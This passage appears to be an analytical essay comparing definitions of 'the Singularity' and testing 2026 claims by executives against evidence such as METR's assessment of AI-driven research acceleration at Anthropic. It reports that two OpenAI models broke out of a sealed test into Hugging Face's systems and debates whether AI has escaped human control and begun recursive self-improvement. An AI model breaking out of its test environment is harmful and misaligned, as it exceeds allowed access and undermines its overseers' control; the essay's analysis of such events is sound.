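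If the researcher's gains grow by a tenth each round, she reaches the self-sustaining point in the second round, while thousands of people are still more intelligent than she is. If her gains shrink by a tenth each round, she never reaches it, even though she ends up far more intelligent than anyone alive. The table assumes rounds of equal length, gains measured in points, constant outside help, and a most intelligent person who starts 60 points above the researcher.

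| Case | Eden's three features | Wood's four elements | Above human level and self-improving | Self-sustaining point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher, each gain half the last | No | No | No | No |
| Researcher, each gain nine-tenths of the last | No | No | Yes, in the 10th round | No |
| Researcher, each gain 1.1 times the last | Only if she becomes superintelligent and history changes course | No | Yes, in the 6th round | Yes, in the 2nd round |
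| Engineered child becomes a violinist | No | No | No | No |
| Engineered child founds a lineage that gains 10 points a generation | No, unless something else accelerates | No | Yes, from the gain she makes | Yes, from the gain she makes |

### Choosing between the definitions

A useful definition should let people date the Singularity and check whether it has happened. It should also pick out something that matters, and leave open whether superhuman intelligence leads to runaway improvement, which is the factual question behind the debate.

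| Definition | Can people date it? | Can people check it? | Does it pick out what matters? | Does it leave the factual question open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Roughly, once they fix the human level | Mostly, for abilities with independent tests | Not always: it counts the violinist | Yes |
| Process | Only its beginning | Yes, by comparing improved and unimproved improvers | Not always: it counts an average scientist who becomes a good one | Yes |
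| Several features together | Often only afterwards | Hardly: a turning point is a matter of judgement | Yes, because it requires importance | No |
| Above human level and self-improving | Roughly | Yes, but they need both tests | Usually, though one tiny gain is enough | Yes, if one further gain is enough; no if it requires a runaway |
| Self-sustaining point | In principle | Only with good data on returns | Yes, if it lasts and isn't too slow | Yes |

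The last column deserves the most weight. If "Singularity" means superhuman intelligence plus a runaway, then it includes a runaway by definition, and anyone asking whether superhuman machines would lead to one has to use other words. The combined meaning has some merit, since it seems to be the one Hawkins had in mind when he denied that there would be a singularity. But it is a poor choice for debating Good's argument, because the word then applies only if that argument succeeds.

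The self-sustaining point is the closest to what Good and Thorstad disagree about, and the hardest to check. Cunningham and colleagues roughly tested for it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, but is rising. The estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and a different measure of capability or productivity could change it substantially.

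The threshold definition works best for dated forecasts, provided that it specifies a human level and a minimum margin. The self-sustaining point is better for arguments about runaway improvement, and it already has a suitable name.

### Dropping the word

That suggests dropping the term "the Singularity" altogether. Writers could instead say "an AI that beats the best specialist in every ability", "recursive self-improvement" or "self-sustaining acceleration", and readers would know which was meant. The term is also used well beyond the subject. Wood observes that Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-moving technology, uses it to mean little more than the disruption of an industry, such as digital photography replacing film.

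In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain why they stopped using a related term, "recursive self-improvement", in a technical sense. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI development that needs no humans. The note and the paper behind it focus instead on the strength of the feedback, which can be expressed as a number.

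Replacing "Singularity" with narrower terms only partly helps, because their meanings drift too. "Recursive self-improvement" was supposed to be one of those narrower terms, and so was "intelligence explosion". In Chalmers's reply, "intelligence explosion" means a rapid rise to superintelligence, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible. Dropping "Singularity" would also make sixty years of writing harder to search and discuss, since Vinge, Kurzweil and their critics all used it. Writers who keep the word can avoid most of the confusion by adding a short definition, such as "the Singularity, meaning the first AI to beat every specialist".

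## Whether the AI systems of 2026 count

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He didn't say what he meant by the word, so journalists supplied their own explanations. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes it as AI surpassing humans. One would check Altman's claim under the first definition by looking at how companies develop AI, and under the second by looking at what AI can do.

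### Who said what

Altman had gone almost as far in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that people could already use AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code without help. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, and Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, report that other executives began using the word "singularity" in 2026.

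| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Altman | The takeoff has started | Process, with no minimum speed |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | "We have entered the singularity" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear, but not fully reached |
| July 2026 | Musk and Altman | We are in the Singularity | Threshold for Musk, process for Altman |
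| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | The world entered the singularity on 1 January | Neither (business growth) |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic | The Singularity began this year | Neither (the pace of science) |

Altman's essay fits the process definition best, provided that people and AI together count as the "self" in self-improvement and that no minimum speed applies. It fits the unpredictability definition badly, because Altman wrote that we are "past the event horizon" but also predicted what AI would do in 2026, what robots might do in 2027 and which parts of life would stay the same in the 2030s. He also described robots that build more robots and revenue that pays for more data centres. Those loops could speed up technological progress even if no AI became more intelligent.

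The essay describes "one smooth curve", so it gives no date for the Singularity to begin. On the podcast Altman said "This is the moment", but The Indian Express reports that he also denied that any single event marked a tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, although Kurzweil also expected smooth curves and defined the Singularity as a period.

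Musk's posts provide less evidence of how he defines the Singularity. He has written that AI is already superhuman in many areas, which suggests a threshold that AI can cross without surpassing humans in every area.

The Collisons' evidence is commercial. Stripe told Kahn that from January, incorporations through its service for new firms more than doubled. Sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. This growth could happen without AI exceeding human level or AI improving AI, so it meets neither definition.

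Clark quoted Vinge as saying that the Singularity is when AI speeds up science to a pace humans will struggle to match. Clark can't have meant full recursive self-improvement, because in the same month he moved his forecast for that from 2028 to 2027, according to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that collects such statements.

In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, had effectively arrived. He later dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", The Week reports. If matching humans were enough for a Singularity, his March claim would mean that one had effectively arrived too.

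### What the critics dispute

Some of Altman's critics object mainly to his use of the word "singularity". Shivam quotes Yampolskiy's remark to Business Insider that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Yampolskiy could say this and still agree with Altman about how fast AI is improving.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman thought the threshold had been met. Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. If a Singularity requires AI to do much of the research, that date conflicts with the claim that the threshold has been met. Under the looser meaning in Altman's essay, the Singularity could begin while people still do nearly all of the research.

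In his reply, Bostrom treated the facts as a matter of degree. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI but thought it still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from its work. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Riemer and Peter, at the University of Sydney, dispute both how the word "singularity" is used and whether current AI fits it. They say the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence *and* repeatedly improves itself. Vinge's essay is less precise than that. Under this definition, lacking either feature would be enough to rule AI out, but they dispute both. They reject the comparison with humans because they deny that intelligence has a single scale, and the claim of self-improvement because of how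 AI models learn.

Marcus tries several definitions of the singularity. In his view, people can still switch AI off, they have not merged with computers, they can still see some way into the future, and no machine far surpasses every expert. He also complains that none of the executives has defined the word. But he doesn't test the weakest claim, made in Altman's essay, that AI has begun to help people make better AI. He mentions the essay only to note that it never defines the term and to call it self-contradictory.

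Others argued about whether AI had escaped human control. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the break-in showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had pursued a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

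Control is not a criterion in either the threshold definition or the process definition. A machine might be superhuman and still obey every instruction, and a computer virus can spread out of control even though it is far below human level. The break-in is evidence of skill at hacking, which is one ability among many.

### Models with frozen weights

A language model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers set them during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Riemer and Peter point out that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and "learned nothing from what it did". Making it more intelligent would take another training run, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a lot of energy. They accept that AI helps by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing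 the software around a model, but people start the loop in which all this happens.

The argument from frozen weights works only if the self that improves has to be a single model, rather than a lineage in which each model helps researchers train the next. Frozen weights don't stop a lineage from improving itself any more than fixed genomes do. The engineered geneticist never became more intelligent herself, but her lineage could still improve itself.

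Improvement comes in rounds, because no result a model produces can change any weights until the next training run. The rounds have been getting shorter. Shivam cites Forbes figures that show gaps of 444, 186 and then 73 days between Anthropic's leading models, and an average of about 60 days across 2026. Faster releases don't necessarily mean larger gains, since companies number their models partly for marketing.

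Riemer and Peter make a stronger point about who starts the loop. Researchers choose the data and launch the training runs, so AI is not improving itself alone. This does not settle whether laboratories that use AI are improving themselves.

A lineage can also get better without improving itself, as the neuroscientist did when she took ready-made drugs. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a possible AI example, a large jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic stated that the gains it could identify came from "human research, not AI assistance". If so, engineers did most of the work behind the jump and might have managed it without the previous model.

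### Which human level the systems reach

The best evidence for superhuman ability comes from mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 unsolved problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs.

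Solving an open problem that many people have tried is a harder test than beating the best specialist, because the whole field has failed to solve it. The test is easier when few people had tried the problem. But if most of the proofs are correct, the model has done something no mathematician could match, at least in quantity.

AI also outperforms skilled people at some parts of AI research. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sped up training code about 52-fold on average in one test, compared with about 4-fold for a skilled human. On an open-ended problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23%. However, people chose that problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic says its models still fall well short in choosing goals for themselves.

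Other evidence suggests that the systems are far from human level. Marcus used a list of ten feats from a bet he had made 18 months earlier. An AI as good as the best human should be able to perform all ten, and by his count current AI could perform at most two. He made the count before OpenAI released its mathematics papers.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that an AI can complete at least half the time. Shivam reports that the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. This growth is very fast, but an AI that fails half of its twelve-hour tasks hasn't yet surpassed an expert who can complete them.

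The four readings of human level therefore give different answers.

| The AI must beat | Do the systems of 2026 do so? |
| --- | --- |
| The median adult in every ability | Probably for much written work; no if the list includes physical skills or learning on the job |
| The best specialist in most abilities | It depends on the list; on Marcus's, no |
| The best specialist in every ability | No |
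| The whole scientific community | Perhaps in parts of mathematics; no overall |

This is the same uneven pattern as System B's, far ahead in some abilities and behind in others. Musk has a good case if being superhuman in many areas is enough, but Marcus is right if an AI has to match the best human at everything. They could therefore disagree about the Singularity even if they agreed on every test result.

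In mathematics, it can also be unclear whose intelligence a result demonstrates. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said late in 2026 that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems, while working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that Claude was above human level, because the credit might belong to Alpöge or to both of them. Vinge's example of a PhD with a good workstation also combines the abilities of a person and a machine.

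### How much AI speeds up AI research

To apply the process definition, we need to know whether better models help to make better models. Most of the available figures come from the companies that build the models, including every figure in this table.

| Company | Measure | Figure | Where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Share of its measured AI research tasks that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | therandomarchivist |
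| Anthropic | Share of the code it adds to its products that Claude writes | More than 80% | Shivam |
| OpenAI | Days of work by AI agents for each day of work by its research staff | 3.1 by August 2026 | therandomarchivist |
| OpenAI | Average cut in the time needed to train a small language model, after the model GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote the process | 43% | therandomarchivist |

Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose those tasks used to take up 26% of the researchers' time and AI now did them instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also played a part in most of the other tasks, or smaller, because leading a task isn't the same as finishing it instantly.

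Kwa (2026), writing for METR, used code output at Anthropic to estimate how much AI has sped up research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions, Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

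An outside assessment by METR followed in November, based on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

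If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace. This is roughly the comparison with an unenhanced colleague that the process definition requires, and it suggests that the lineage of Claude models helps improve itself. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which is less than double.

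The evidence has serious weaknesses. The scores came from Anthropic, and METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in general intelligence. METR added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

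Anthropic had published lower figures. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that research sped up in between, because METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models in its data.

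Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. But the polls and the index could both be roughly right, because if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast.

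The bare process definition probably counts Anthropic's research in 2026, as long as the "self" in self-improvement includes the researchers and improvement at well-defined tasks is enough. It is much less clear when this began. Lorica reports that factors other than AI probably played the larger part in the acceleration of late 2025, and Anthropic credited the Mythos jump to people. A definition that limits outside help still excludes the models by themselves. METR found that the models worked mainly as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

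RSI Arena, an experiment described by therandomarchivist, tested whether AI agents could carry out a round of training. Ten agents each received a basic language model and a budget for experiments. All ten turned the model into a working assistant, and the best agent closed a median of 76% of the gap between the starting model and a reference version. This shows that AI can do much of a simplified round of training, but not that the resulting assistant could then train a better one.

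### Whether the loop sustains itself

Faster progress doesn't show that a process has reached the self-sustaining point, because outside help may be growing too. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. That rules out one cause of the acceleration, but a company whose computing power keeps growing at the old rate still gets more of it every year. Testing for the self-sustaining point would require knowing how large the gains would have been with a fixed supply of chips.

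The answer also depends on whether one counts gains by the year or by the round. At the old pace, a model that arrived 186 days after its predecessor brought 186 days' worth of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, a model that arrives after 60 days brings 60 × 1.9 = 114 days' worth. Progress per year has nearly doubled, but progress per model has fallen by almost 40%. This would count under a definition of the self-sustaining point that requires each year to bring at least as much progress as the last, but not under one that requires the same of each round. The figures are rough, but the same question arises whenever a laboratory releases models more often.

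Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI capability to AI research, though growing, had been too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. METR's finding doesn't overturn this, because a laboratory can double its pace and then stay at the new pace without accelerating further.

According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of important limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the following year. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. By November, all six researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.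 These forecasts concern a stronger kind of self-improvement than METR measured.

### What speakers gain or risk by their wording

Altman's word "gentle" attracted almost as much comment as "singularity." According to Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the title is part of an effort to persuade people that superintelligence will be manageable, even mundane. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi objects that the essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. Describing the Singularity as a process that happens "bit by bit" makes it sound less frightening than calling it a threshold, although both descriptions could apply to the same machines.

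The gradual version is also hard to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and calls Hassabis's word "foothills" safer. It is safer partly because it doesn't commit Hassabis to how much progress remains before the singularity or how long that progress will take.

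Riemer and Peter see a different advantage in dramatic language. If people describe the Hugging Face break-in as an agent "going rogue", they blame the technology and excuse the engineers who failed to contain it. Talk of an emerging superintelligence could make a security failure sound like an achievement.

Strong wording can also prompt demands that a company may not welcome. When Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", he asked the industry to change course, and a member of Congress responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies had made a more precise request, asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could track. That condition describes a process, and people can argue about whether it has been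 met without agreeing on what "singularity" means.

People who use a defined term can also be bound by it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy. Altman gave no such test for his remark about the singularity, and no OpenAI policy depended on whether he was right.
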